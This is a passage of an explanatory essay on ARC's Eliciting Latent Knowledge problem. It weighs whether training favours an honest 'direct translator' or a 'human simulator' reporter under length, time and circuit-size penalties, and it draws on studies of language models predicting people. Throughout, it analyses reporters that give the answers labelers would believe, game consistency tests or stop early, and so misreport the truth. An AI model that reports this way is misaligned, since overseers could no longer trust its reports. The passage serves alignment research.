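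Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter that answers questions about two cases separately is in a similar position, because it doesn't know which other cases the developers will compare with this one. According to them, one prover can work out the most convincing thing to say in polynomial space, meaning its memory use grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Two provers have to find a story that holds up under every combination of questions, and in general they can't do this even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best policy for two provers on a much broader class of problems than for one. Two cooperating provers who can't communicate are also much more powerful than two competing provers, as in debate.

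But the verifier in these results chooses questions that expose a false claim. If the map can't be colored with three colors, any answers the provers agree on in advance will fail on some pair of questions. Labelers have no such guarantee. Their checks are more like questions about a map that can be colored in many ways, where the provers can show that their coloring is valid but not that it matches the one in the atlas. Similarly, the story in which memory reads protect the diamond passes the labelers' checks even though it is false.

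The results also concern the hardest problems of a given size, and many maps are easy to color. A bad reporter can take its story from the labelers' model, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. It uses the same model in every case and can correct it with the same intermediate model, so its answers can agree without any communication between the cases. The comparison would support a growing cost only if the checks ruled out every story that a small model can generate.

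### Labels that get harder as the predictor grows

Imitative generalization is one way to tie the labelers' model to the predictor's size. It lets people adopt the best net that gradient descent can find, so the model they use grows with the predictor. But according to Christiano and colleagues, in the worst case the best net has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People could then use it to predict the footage but would have no way to label the diamond.

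They might still learn to read such a net. ARC imagines aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, along with a program that renders the simulation as video. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we had it, we might recognize ourselves in it after only a few years. ARC can't yet describe how people would know they had found the right correspondence for any net they might receive.

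*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalizes the idea by giving the human evaluator a linear map, Ψ, that translates the AI model's internal representation into human terms. The evaluator's beliefs about the relevant features then match the model's, which removes the ambiguity in the evaluator's feedback. A reporter would have to apply Ψ to simulate this evaluator in full, so the cost of simulation would grow with the cost of translation. But developers would need Ψ before they could collect the labels, and Ψ is what they wanted the reporter to learn.

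If the labelers' AI assistants have no translation of what the predictor knows, the simulator's computation time is most likely to keep growing when the assistants investigate each case from scratch and use more computation as the predictor grows. The predictor must also have already worked out the fact in question, so that the translator can look it up, and the fact must not be discoverable from the footage or a smaller model. The simulator's description might hardly get longer, since the same short instructions can direct a bigger investigation. Developers would therefore have to penalize computation time, because a penalty on description length could still select the simulator.

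## Can the reporter reuse what the predictor already knows about people?

The invented figures so far assume that the reporter has to learn the labelers' whole model of the world from scratch to simulate them. But a predictor that forecasts footage of people already has to model how they behave. For example, to predict whether a guard who glances at a monitor will yawn or reach for the alarm, it has to model what the guard concludes. A reporter that can reuse this model of people only has to find it in the predictor and use it to work out how a labeler would answer the question.

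Christiano worried about this in 2021, some months before ARC's report. He imagined an honest policy and an instrumental policy that share almost all their computation, which goes into working out what is happening in the world, and differ only in the last step, where they extract an answer. In his made-up figures, the world model takes a trillion bits. The instrumental policy needs another 1,000 bits to locate the part of that model that represents what people will enter into the training set. The honest policy needs another 10,000 bits for rules that express the world model in natural language. These rules are partly redundant, because the world model already represents people who know what the words mean. A penalty on length would therefore favor the instrumental policy, though the difference is only 9,000 bits in a trillion.

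### The strawberry and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, had described a similar problem in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. User1 puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. They want the AI to learn about strawberries, but its only labels are the button presses. A chain of causes leads from the strawberry through User2's eyes and mind to her hand, and concepts further along the chain predict the presses better. If User2 slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a model of the control room can explain that label, while no fact about strawberries can.

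Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about accuracy, while Christiano's is about length. If every label is correct, the banana peel no longer matters, but the difference in length remains. According to Arbital, the problem may also appear late. An AI system that understands strawberries but not User2 can only learn about strawberries. Once it understands her psychology, her judgment becomes the better explanation of the labels. Reuse also becomes more useful later, because a more capable predictor has a better model of people. ARC argued that the simulator's length stays constant as the predictor grows, but with reuse it could even fall.

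As one remedy, Arbital considers forbidding the learned concept from passing through the AI's model of User2. But a model of User2 could reappear elsewhere. The AI might define a strawberry by properties so complicated that they amount to a description of what User2 would accept. Possible countermeasures include capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough, and regularizing the system so that all inference about User2 stays in one place.

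### Finding a person in an unfamiliar model

"What the labeler would say" is a short phrase in English, but the reporter has to express it in terms of the predictor's nodes. If the predictor represents the world as particles, the labeler is a collection of particles and her answer is a vibration in the air. A rule for locating that answer might be as long as a rule for locating a diamond. Extracting the labelers' evidence can be difficult for the same reason.

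Finding the labeler is not enough either. *The ELK Framing I've Used* considers an optimizer searching for outcomes a person would like. People can't judge raw sensor states, so besides emulating the person, the optimizer would probably have to emulate whatever turns those states into a text description, and then show the description to the emulated person.

Most scenes that a SmartVault predictor forecasts contain no labeler. The predictor may have worked out what a guard will do in the next minute, but not how a labeler in another building would answer a question after watching the tape twice. To find that out, the simulator has to set up an imaginary labeling session and run the predictor's model of people on it.

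Reusing parts of the predictor can shorten the simulator's description, but the simulator may still be slow because it has to run the parts it reuses. In the earlier invented example, the predictor spent 10¹⁶ steps on a forecast and the translator needed 10¹³ steps to read every node. If the simulator has to rerun the whole predictor on the imaginary session, it is a thousand times slower than the translator. If it can run only the part that models people, and that part does a ten-thousandth of the work, it needs 10¹² steps and is ten times faster than the translator.

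Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a follow-up to Christiano's proposal, assumes a more convenient predictor, one that deduces statements from a world model. The mimicking reporter looks for a statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A. It can treat Q as a string of characters without interpreting it. This takes very few bits, but only because the predictor has already deduced the statement and stored it in a form the reporter can look up.

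Language models come close to meeting this condition. Developers train them to predict text that people wrote, so a reporter can describe the case, add the question and read off the likely reply. The model's output is already in words, so the reporter doesn't have to find a person among the model's internal nodes. The same shortcut would work with a video predictor if its training footage included labeling sessions with sound. Christiano's 1,000-bit pointer relies on a similar shortcut, since labels are computer records that a predictor may learn to forecast.

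A reporter that simulates its labelers could reuse the predictor's ability to predict what people say, even if the predictor's internal concepts were alien to us. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs. That system should still predict well what individuals say. The translator has no equivalent ability to reuse, because nobody trains the predictor to output plain statements of what is true.

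*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains why the true answer may be harder to find. People have some procedure for deciding whether an object is a tree, and it can give the wrong answer for a convincing fake. Learning that procedure, including its mistakes, helps a model predict human behavior much more than learning what people would call a tree after years of studying biology. Asking the model for "the actual tree" doesn't solve this, because the model still has to work out what those words refer to.

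The same post allows for a more hopeful case, in which the concept of an actual tree is useful to the predictor's best guess about the world, or easy to derive from that guess. If supervision is strong enough, answering honestly might then take fewer resources than simulating the labelers' answers. But the author expects the predictor's concepts to diverge further from people's as the predictor becomes more capable.

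### Making the honest answer pay for itself

Christiano responded to the 9,000-bit gap by looking for a way to measure length that doesn't count the same knowledge twice. Suppose, for example, that people might use the word "diamond" in any of eight equally likely ways. Recording which one they use takes three bits, and so does recording the honest reporter's rule for the word. But if the two are known to agree, the usage follows from the rule, so three bits are enough for both.

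Christiano proposed a network with two heads, meaning two output branches on top of a shared world model. One head answers honestly and the other predicts what people would say. Training chooses the parameters in two stages:

1. It chooses both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
2. It chooses the rest of the world model, keeping only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of trusted cases.

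The first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally take N/2, but Christiano assumed that only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people would use language correctly on the trusted cases. Because the agreement condition rules out all the others, it saves 10,000 bits:

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is the same length as the instrumental policy, so the honest head saves as much length as it adds. It can't save more, because the network could always make its heads agree by replacing one with a copy of the other.

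To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding cases in which a simple labeling process goes wrong and a more careful one catches the error. He assumed that it takes 1,000 bits to predict the simple labels and 2,000 to predict the careful ones, which might come from people working with AI assistants. The main head has to match the corrected labels, so it can't just predict the simple process. The main possibilities are then:

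| Main head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | Predicts simple labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Answers honestly | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts simple labels | At least 2,000 | Less than 1,000 | More than N + 1,000 |

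The honest combination in the first row wins only by a small margin, and only under assumptions that Christiano called "somewhat-heroic". The last row, for instance, requires the careful and simple processes to agree so often by default that their agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits.

Christiano's two-stage method also moves a hard search problem into training. A penalty on length alone could in principle produce the same compression, but the resulting network would have to solve that problem every time it answered a question. Christiano was optimistic that gradient descent could handle the search by updating the two sets of parameters in turn.

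Hubinger examined whether the problem would arise, since a world model that includes people should include a lot of information about natural language, which the honest reporter might reuse just as the mimicking reporter does. He thought this could very plausibly close the gap without any special training. But it would fail if the predictor modeled people neuron by neuron, because that model would contain no rules of language to copy. It would also fail if the predictor had a usable model of how people put facts into words, but with their biases built in. The shortest way to reuse that model would be to copy it with its mistakes, which would turn the honest reporter into a mimic.

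He then found several ways to defeat the two-stage method. The method rewards a network for satisfying a condition that few world models satisfy, and agreement between honest and human answers is only one such condition. A mimicking network could instead require that one part of each training case be predictable from the rest, which would determine most of the world model and could save far more than 10,000 bits. An honest network could add the same requirement, but that requirement might already determine how people use language, so the agreement condition would save few additional bits.

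Hubinger tried to prevent this by applying the condition to all possible inputs instead of the training data. People can't answer every question correctly, so the heads would have to agree only on questions that the people in the world model should understand. But a world model whose people understand nothing passes that test automatically. The condition is then easy to satisfy, so it no longer saves the bits that were supposed to offset those needed for honesty. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to that version of the method. He suggested limiting the test to basic facts about the world, if developers could specify those without referring to people.

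### Why ARC set reuse aside

By December 2021, Christiano and colleagues no longer considered reuse the main danger, though they thought it almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. If a method only stops the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the reporter can build its own, and a simulator that does so can still be shorter than the translator.

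In the earlier Game of Life example, the simulator without reuse became shorter than the translator at 3,812 grid cells per object. Suppose the simulator replaces the 15,000 bits for the labelers' model, and the few bits for the objects' sizes, with Christiano's 1,000-bit pointer. It still needs 3,000 bits for inference and 2,000 for extraction, which brings its total to 6,000 bits, and it becomes shorter at 1,000 cells. If it can reuse the inference procedure too, it becomes shorter at 400. Blocking reuse would move the crossover back to 3,812 cells, but the simulator would still be shorter for larger objects.

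ARC expected a method that defeats the self-sufficient simulator to rely on something other than description length. The two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects, so the self-sufficient one is probably harder to defeat. It is also a simpler counterexample, because it applies to predictors in any domain, including those that have learned nothing about people.

Reuse might also help the translator. ARC had considered favoring reporters that work with only a few possible predictors. A translator refers to many specific nodes in the predictor, so its parameters already contain a good deal of information about the predictor. Specifying the two together might therefore take hardly more bits than specifying the predictor alone. This is close to Christiano's earlier idea that the honest head could offset its own complexity by helping to specify the rest of the model.

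The idea stops working if the predictor has a very short description, because there is little left to compress. A world with people in it takes many bits to describe, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would help the translator enough. The simulator also completely specifies how people answer questions, so it compresses the human part of the predictor just as well, and it is shorter than the translator. Any advantage for the translator therefore has to come from the rest of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues expected other attempts to exploit shared parameters to end up "treading water" in the same way.

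That reply concerns length, and reuse might matter more for computation time. The translator's advantage there was that it could look up the predictor's inferences. If the predictor has already inferred what the labelers will conclude, the simulator can look that up too. This is most likely when the labelers' conclusions affect something the predictor has to forecast, such as whether the labelers call the police. Developers who rely on a time penalty therefore have a reason to keep labeling sessions and their consequences out of the predictor's training data.

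### How much training a language model needs to predict people

Centaur, a model of human behavior in psychology experiments, gives some idea of how much a language model has to learn before it predicts people well. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*). They started from the language model Llama 3.1 70B, left its 70 billion parameters unchanged, and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters (about 105 million, or 0.15% of the original number). The training data were written versions of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

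The researchers then tested how much probability the model gave to the choices of people it had not seen. They measured the loss as the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better:

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialized cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the adapter | 0.58 | 56% |

Before any training on these data, Llama made fairly good predictions from just a description of the experiment, and came close to the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The adapter then improved the predictions substantially, and Centaur also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

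The adapter has 105 million parameters, but a penalty on length might have selected a smaller one. Under such a penalty, extra bits are worthwhile only if they save at least as many bits in describing the data. The improvement from 0.58 to 0.44 saves about 0.2 bits per choice, or roughly 2 million bits over 10 million choices, which is roughly the longest adapter it could justify. That is still 2,000 times as long as Christiano's 1,000-bit pointer, although the adapter has to cover 160 experiments rather than one kind of question.

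Other researchers have disputed what Centaur learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose option A. Centaur often still gave the answers that fitted the original task, which suggests that it had picked up statistical patterns in the data without following the instructions. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well from that person's real earlier choices, but its behavior departs systematically from people's when it has to generate a whole series of choices itself.

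Both criticisms are relevant to the human simulator. Drifting over a long series of answers would matter less, because a reporter has to predict only one answer at a time. Missing a change in instructions could matter more, because a simulator that relies on patterns in the training questions might fail on unfamiliar ones. Such failures would make it unreliable, but wouldn't by themselves make it honest.

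Predicting particular individuals has proved difficult. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models extensive information about members of an American survey panel and asked them to answer as those people would. Over 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the people's answers and the models' answers averaged only about 0.2. The models' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

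An earlier test was more encouraging. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it simulate the people interviewed. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That survey asks about stable attitudes and circumstances, many of which are likely to come up in a long interview.

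A human simulator doesn't have to imitate one labeler's quirks, because ARC assumes that the labels in training are correct and that labelers are confident of them. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant here because it scores how well models predict the distribution of people's answers, using 20 datasets of human behavior. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common, and 100 is perfect. The best model scored only 40.8. However, further training to follow instructions improved predictions on questions where most people agreed, though it worsened them where people were divided. Labelers who are confident about a diamond would probably mostly agree.

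*SimBench* also found that larger models predicted people better, but that giving a model more computation to reason before it answered did not improve its predictions. In the chess results, search likewise added little to the prediction of ordinary moves. If the same is true of labelers, a simulator mostly needs knowledge that a large predictor already has, and a penalty on computation time would do little to discourage simulation. But these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the questions required an hour of careful investigation.

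### Tracking what somebody else believes

To simulate a labeler, a reporter also has to distinguish what is true from what the labeler has had a chance to find out. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model does this. They gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked it what one character believes a container holds. They then changed the model's activations to see which ones affected its answer.

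The model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag for its position in the story, and stores related tags together. To answer the question, it uses the tags for the character and the container to find the tag for the drink, which it then uses to retrieve the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model creates another tag for who sees whom. It uses this tag in a further lookback to retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs.

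Working out what somebody learned by watching takes an extra step. The first two lookbacks are probably much like what the model would need for a plain question about the container, while the third is specific to who can see whom. The extra step doesn't add running time, because all the lookbacks happen within the model's fixed number of layers. The lookbacks also don't add much to the reporter's description, because the model already contains the mechanism for them.

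In stories like these, the truth may be as easy to find as a character's beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations. The classifiers could identify whether a statement was true from a character's viewpoint and whether it was true from an all-knowing narrator's. Both used the same kind of rule, so there was no sign of a gap like Christiano's between 1,000 and 10,000 bits.

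These language models learned from text that people wrote, which describes the world in human concepts and shows how people talk about it. This makes both what is true and what people believe easier to find in them than in the predictor of ARC's thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues worry that as language models improve, it will become less clear whether the models are reporting their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

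A predictor at the other extreme, trained only on footage of an empty vault, might represent light, metal and camera circuits in detail but have no model of a labeler. The simulator would then have to learn how labelers think from their answers alone, and it would need all the bits that reusing such a model would have saved. A predictor trained on plenty of footage of people might contain a good model of them, but the reporter might need a long rule to locate it. Experiments on language models can't determine how long that rule would be, because in a language model the reporter never has to locate the model of people.

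## Can a bad reporter avoid most of the cost?

The costs counted so far are for a reporter that works out what a labeler would see and conclude, but training checks only whether the answers match the labels. If some other function matches them with a shorter description or less computation, a penalty on that measure will favor it over both the human simulator and the direct translator, even if simulation takes a lot of computation.

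### Answering without a model of the labelers

Suppose developers have no predictor and train an AI system on questions paired with correct answers that people worked out. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the system is more likely to learn to figure out the answers than to predict what people think. Predicting people takes the same reasoning plus an extra step, which is worthwhile only if the labels contain human mistakes.

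A reporter can reason from the predictor's inputs to an answer without using the latent state. The post treats the human simulator as one example of this kind of self-reasoning reporter, the one that reasons much as people do. Others could use different concepts and still correctly answer every question that people can.

A self-reasoning reporter never has to use more resources than the human simulator, and it may use far fewer. It doesn't need the labelers' beliefs about robbers if simpler rules give the same answers in training. It also doesn't have to do as much computation as a labeler's brain does in an hour. In the invented Game of Life figures, the full simulator takes about 20,000 bits. If rules good enough for the training questions take only 4,000, the self-reasoning reporter becomes shorter than the translator at 600 grid cells per object, compared with 3,812 for the full simulator.

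Hiding evidence from the predictor also becomes less effective. If a visitor privately tells the labelers that the pedestal is empty, a human simulator has to work out what the visitor said. A self-reasoning reporter can instead use anything in the footage that tends to go with an empty pedestal, because the training labels match the truth. The visit still causes it difficulty only when the footage gives no hint that the pedestal is empty.

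Such a reporter would probably fail on the memory attack. If it has learned to say that the diamond is safe whenever the footage shows a diamond and nobody reaching for it, it will say so even as the robber walks away. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes such failures to a lack of ability, since a reporter doesn't learn to answer harder questions from ones that people can answer. According to the post, some self-reasoning reporters might generalize a little further than people in some areas, but probably not much, because learning to answer fewer questions is easier than learning to answer more.

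This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result, and the post acknowledges an exception. People may observe an answer they could never have worked out. For example, the owner might open the vault the next morning and find the pedestal empty. Labels based on such observations could teach a reporter things labelers couldn't have inferred from the footage, so they would rule out the crudest self-reasoning reporters. They would help with the memory attack only if somebody discovered the theft.

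### Stored inferences and shortcuts

A reporter that does need to infer what happened may be able to do the work before anyone asks a question. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, define amortized inference as the flexible reuse of earlier inferences to answer many related questions. Most standard inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. People do remember. In Gershman and Goodman's example, most people can't make out a picture at first, but once they have seen that it shows a dalmatian, they recognize it immediately every time.

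To test whether people also reuse inferences in a Bayes net, they described a small hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 50%. Any other officer defects with probability 70% if their superior does and 30% if not. One question was how likely a middle-ranking officer was to have defected, given whether each of two subordinates had. If both had, the answer is 84%. A harder question was how likely the general was to have defected, and one way to answer it is to work out the middle officer's probability first.

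Gershman and Goodman gave 73 people the easier question first and another 73 the harder one first. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was not significant in the other order. In a second experiment, answering the easier question first made people faster at the harder one, relative to a similar question with nothing to reuse. The correlation is modest, but together the results suggest that some people stored the first inference and reused it.

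A machine can do much more of this in advance. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes algorithms that learn to run a Bayes net backward. The net's own rules go from causes to observations, while the learned rules start from the observations and sample a likely explanation. Learning these rules takes computation upfront, but each later question takes much less.

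A time penalty counts the steps a reporter takes to answer a question but not the steps spent training it. In the earlier example of labels from the vault's operator, an attack used three of a hundred software vulnerabilities, so a best-effort simulator might have to consider 161,700 combinations. Suppose only 50 of these defeat the camera. Training could find them once and store them at about 17 bits each, or fewer than 900 bits in total. The reporter would then check 50 combinations per question instead of 161,700.

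Gershman and Goodman note that storing more complex inferences saves more time but takes more memory. That memory adds to a reporter's description length. If each of the 10³⁰ combinations of vulnerabilities had to be handled separately, no reporter could store them all. But a reporter wouldn't need to store them all if a simple pattern separated most of the successful attacks in the training set from the rest, much as chess networks can recognize many good moves without searching.

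A shortcut of this kind depends on which questions came up during training. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) propose that people answer questions about probability with a learned recognition model that adapts to the questions they usually meet. They use this to explain why people sometimes give too little weight to new evidence and sometimes too little to prior knowledge. In a new experiment, they changed which error people made by changing the mix of questions.

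Penalizing computation time can encourage the same dependence in a machine. For example, a model might learn to predict balls bouncing in a box, where each ball mostly hits its neighbors. Checking only neighboring balls for collisions is faster than checking every pair, and it works throughout training. Once the balls mix, the model starts to miss collisions. Training on more varied cases would prevent this, but developers can do that only if they know which cases to add and can label them.

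#### A shortcut learned from human judgments

Models trained on human judgments pick up shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models, which learn to score a language model's responses from people's choices between pairs of responses. In a sample of the training data, when only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used a lot of jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by rewarding lists and jargon.

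To separate these features from response quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'. The models agreed with people most on lists, which people also liked. They disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

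So these models learned from human choices without learning to simulate the people who made them. But unlike the labels ARC imagines, preferences between responses are noisy, and the reward models only have to match them approximately. The experiment shows that training can find a substitute for human judgment that takes little compute, but it doesn't show that such a substitute could fit every label.

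The shortcuts were also easy to expose because people could judge the rewritten pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on examples in which the longer or vaguer response was worse, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Developers couldn't make such examples if a reporter's shortcut failed only in cases that labelers also get wrong.

### Stopping before the truth is known

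A reporter can also save computation by answering before the predictor has finished. Christiano and colleagues first considered this as a way to favor honesty. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can answer from the nodes for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

They therefore proposed letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to use, and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is similar to attaching a reporter at every layer of a neural network and preferring the ones that branch off early. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and recompute everything else without penalty.

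In the version with sample code, the reporter receives the early footage, the actions and the random numbers behind the predictor's latent state. It has to recompute any part of the latent state it uses. Later parts depend on earlier ones, so they take longer to recompute, and an ordinary time penalty is enough. A self-reasoning reporter with a crude but adequate model of the vault might still do well under this penalty, since it wouldn't have to recompute much of the latent state.

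The penalty works against a simple human simulator in some cases. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't do so until the predictor has also computed the rip, because the rip is how labelers will find out.

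Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a robber who tampers first. The robber makes the camera show a safe diamond permanently, leaves no clue that a person could notice, and goes through with the theft only if nobody will detect it. With invented times, and a predictor that works through the evening in order, the case looks like this:

| Minute | Event | What the predictor can now tell |
|---|---|---|
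| 10 | The robber tampers with the camera | Labelers will believe that the diamond is safe |
| 40 | The robber takes the diamond | The diamond is gone |
| 60 | The footage ends | Everything that labelers will see |

The translator needs the first 40 minutes and a simple human simulator needs all 60. A third reporter looks for any argument that either the diamond will stay in the room or labelers will believe it did, and answers yes when it finds one. A coarse simulation might provide such an argument, because it runs quickly and its prediction is sometimes confident enough to decide the answer. This reporter stops at minute 10 and gives the wrong answer.

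When the answer is yes, stopping as soon as either of two conditions is met never takes longer than waiting for one of them, apart from the work of checking both. Christiano and colleagues add that an even faster reporter could answer yes as soon as labelers are very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone. When the predictor is huge, each further step takes so much computation that even a long search for a reason to stop can save computation overall.

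Training will favor the shortcut if it ever saves time on the training set. Suppose a camera freezes at minute 10 on a picture of the diamond, and nobody enters the vault all evening. The labelers don't notice the fault and say that the diamond is safe, which is correct. The predictor can compute at minute 10 what they will believe, but it has to keep predicting events in the vault until minute 60 to rule out a theft. The shortcut skips predicting the last 50 minutes and still matches the label.

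Labels from an operator who tampered early and then stole the diamond would penalize this shortcut. But the reporter could replace the ordinary observer's conclusion with a best-effort simulator's, which would take more work and still miss the memory attack. If the vault's AI system chooses plans by the reporter's answers, its search may also favor early, undetectable tampering because the reporter then calls the diamond safe.

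#### Restricting what the reporter can read

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest tried to exploit the same difference by limiting how many activations the reporter could use. ARC found that letting the reporter choose its activations case by case leads to much the same counterexample. Sometimes it takes fewer activations to determine what people will believe than what is true, and the reporter will be dishonest in those cases.

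A fixed set of activations for each question would prevent that choice, but it might also make honesty impossible, because if the predictor stores a list of claims about the world in some internal language, the claim about the diamond may be in a different place each time. If the reporter gets a random set of activations instead, and simulating labelers takes far fewer activations than translation, then nearly every set that allows translation will allow simulation too.

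Abram Demski proposed a test in which developers edit the predictor's latent state instead of only reading it. They would make the smallest change that alters the reporter's answer, for example from "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone". They would then rerun the rest of the prediction and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense together. If the reporter is a translator, this change should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, and the rerun should show what follows.

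The Center's counterexample is a reporter that treats one fixed part of the latent state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the labelers. If somebody has altered the signal, it simulates how the labelers would answer if they supposed the diamond were gone. Altering the signal can be a much smaller change than removing the diamond, so the test will select that change and the reporter will pass.

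### Translating in one mode and simulating in another

A reporter can use more than one method. When developers train a sequence of reporters and the predictor acquires a new way of predicting, the reporter may keep translating the old way and add a human simulator for the new one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that translating the old mode takes 6,000 bits, translating the new mode takes another 50,000, and a human simulator takes 20,000. If the penalty applies only to changes from the previous reporter, the penalty is 20,000 bits for adding the simulator and 50,000 for adding the new translation. Removing the old translation would add to the penalty without improving the answers, so it stays, and the resulting mixture has 26,000 bits. A penalty on total length would instead favor using the simulator for everything, at 20,000 bits.

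Such a mixture could be hard to recognize. A predictor might use one mode for people moving around the building and another for electronics. The reporter might translate the first mode and truthfully mention a burglar whom labelers would have overlooked. If developers tested it only with hidden burglars, they would conclude that it was honest. But it would still simulate the labelers on questions about electronics, so if asked about the memory attack, it would say that the camera was working.

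The translator might be able to keep up with the predictor if the predictor changes gradually enough. For instance, a predictor that models some regions of the Game of Life as cells and others as gliders might learn to convert gliders into cells when it needs more detail, and the translator could then use that conversion. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might make better predictions by spending the bits for that conversion on its glider model instead, until that model replaces the cell model.

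The Center also thought that if developers compressed the latent state, the best compressor in practice would translate in some places and do something closer to simulation in others. Consistency checks could encourage a different mixture, in which the reporter simulates labelers on questions they can answer and makes up a simple, consistent story about everything else.

### Credit for depending on the predictor

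Self-reasoning reporters and human simulators both save resources by ignoring most of what the predictor has inferred. ARC's idea of favoring reporters that work with only a few possible predictors would penalize this. But a bad reporter could memorize what its predictor looks like, spot-check it at random before each answer, and give a nonsense answer if the check fails. It would then work with only one predictor, as the translator does.

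An even shorter trick can defeat ARC's formula, which scores a reporter higher if it doesn't work with any predictor much smaller than the real one. A bad reporter can memorize just the real predictor's size and output nonsense whenever it is given a smaller predictor.

A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, tries to prevent these tricks. It measures size by counting the logic gates needed to build the reporter and the predictor as circuits. Storing a fact and carrying out a step of computation both take gates, so developers don't have to choose separate weights for description length and computation time. Whether gates happen to strike the right balance is uncertain. In simplified form, the penalty is:

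gates in the reporter − gates in the smallest predictor it works with

The full version asks how much one learns about the predictor from the fact that the reporter works with it. Knowing only that a predictor has a million gates leaves 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so memorizing the size earns a bad reporter nothing. The translator works only if the predictor has made all the right inferences and stored them in the right places, so it gets credit for the whole predictor. A human simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people gets credit only for that model. The translator therefore has the smaller penalty if

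translator < simulator + predictor − predictor's model of people.

Suppose the predictor has a million gates, of which 100,000 model people, and the human simulator has 20,000. The translator would need fewer than 20,000 gates to win without the credit, but can have up to 920,000 with it. Against a self-reasoning reporter of 20,000 gates that uses nothing in the predictor, the limit would be 1,020,000, because that reporter gets no credit.

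Memorizing the predictor gate by gate doesn't help the simulator either, because each gate it checks adds one gate to its credit but at least one to its size. Storing facts it could look up has a similar drawback, because the reporter then depends on less of the predictor. The most serious remaining threat is a test that confirms what the whole predictor looks like by examining a few of its results. Even then, the translator would keep an advantage about the size of the test.

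On this basis, the proposal claims that the new term always helps translation compared with penalizing circuit size alone. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since a translator of two million gates would still lose in the example. But counting gates makes one of ARC's worst cases less likely. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, but a circuit that applies them to every cell at every step needs many gates, so a large predictor usually gives the translator a large credit. If the translator always needed only 0.1% as many gates as the predictor, it would win at any size, whereas a plain length penalty could still select the simulator.

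The calculation is for idealized circuits, and some steps use approximations. To use the penalty in training, developers would have to estimate how hard it is to reconstruct the predictor from the fact that a given reporter works with it. The proposal doesn't include a method for making that estimate for a neural network.

### Extracting a translator from a bad reporter

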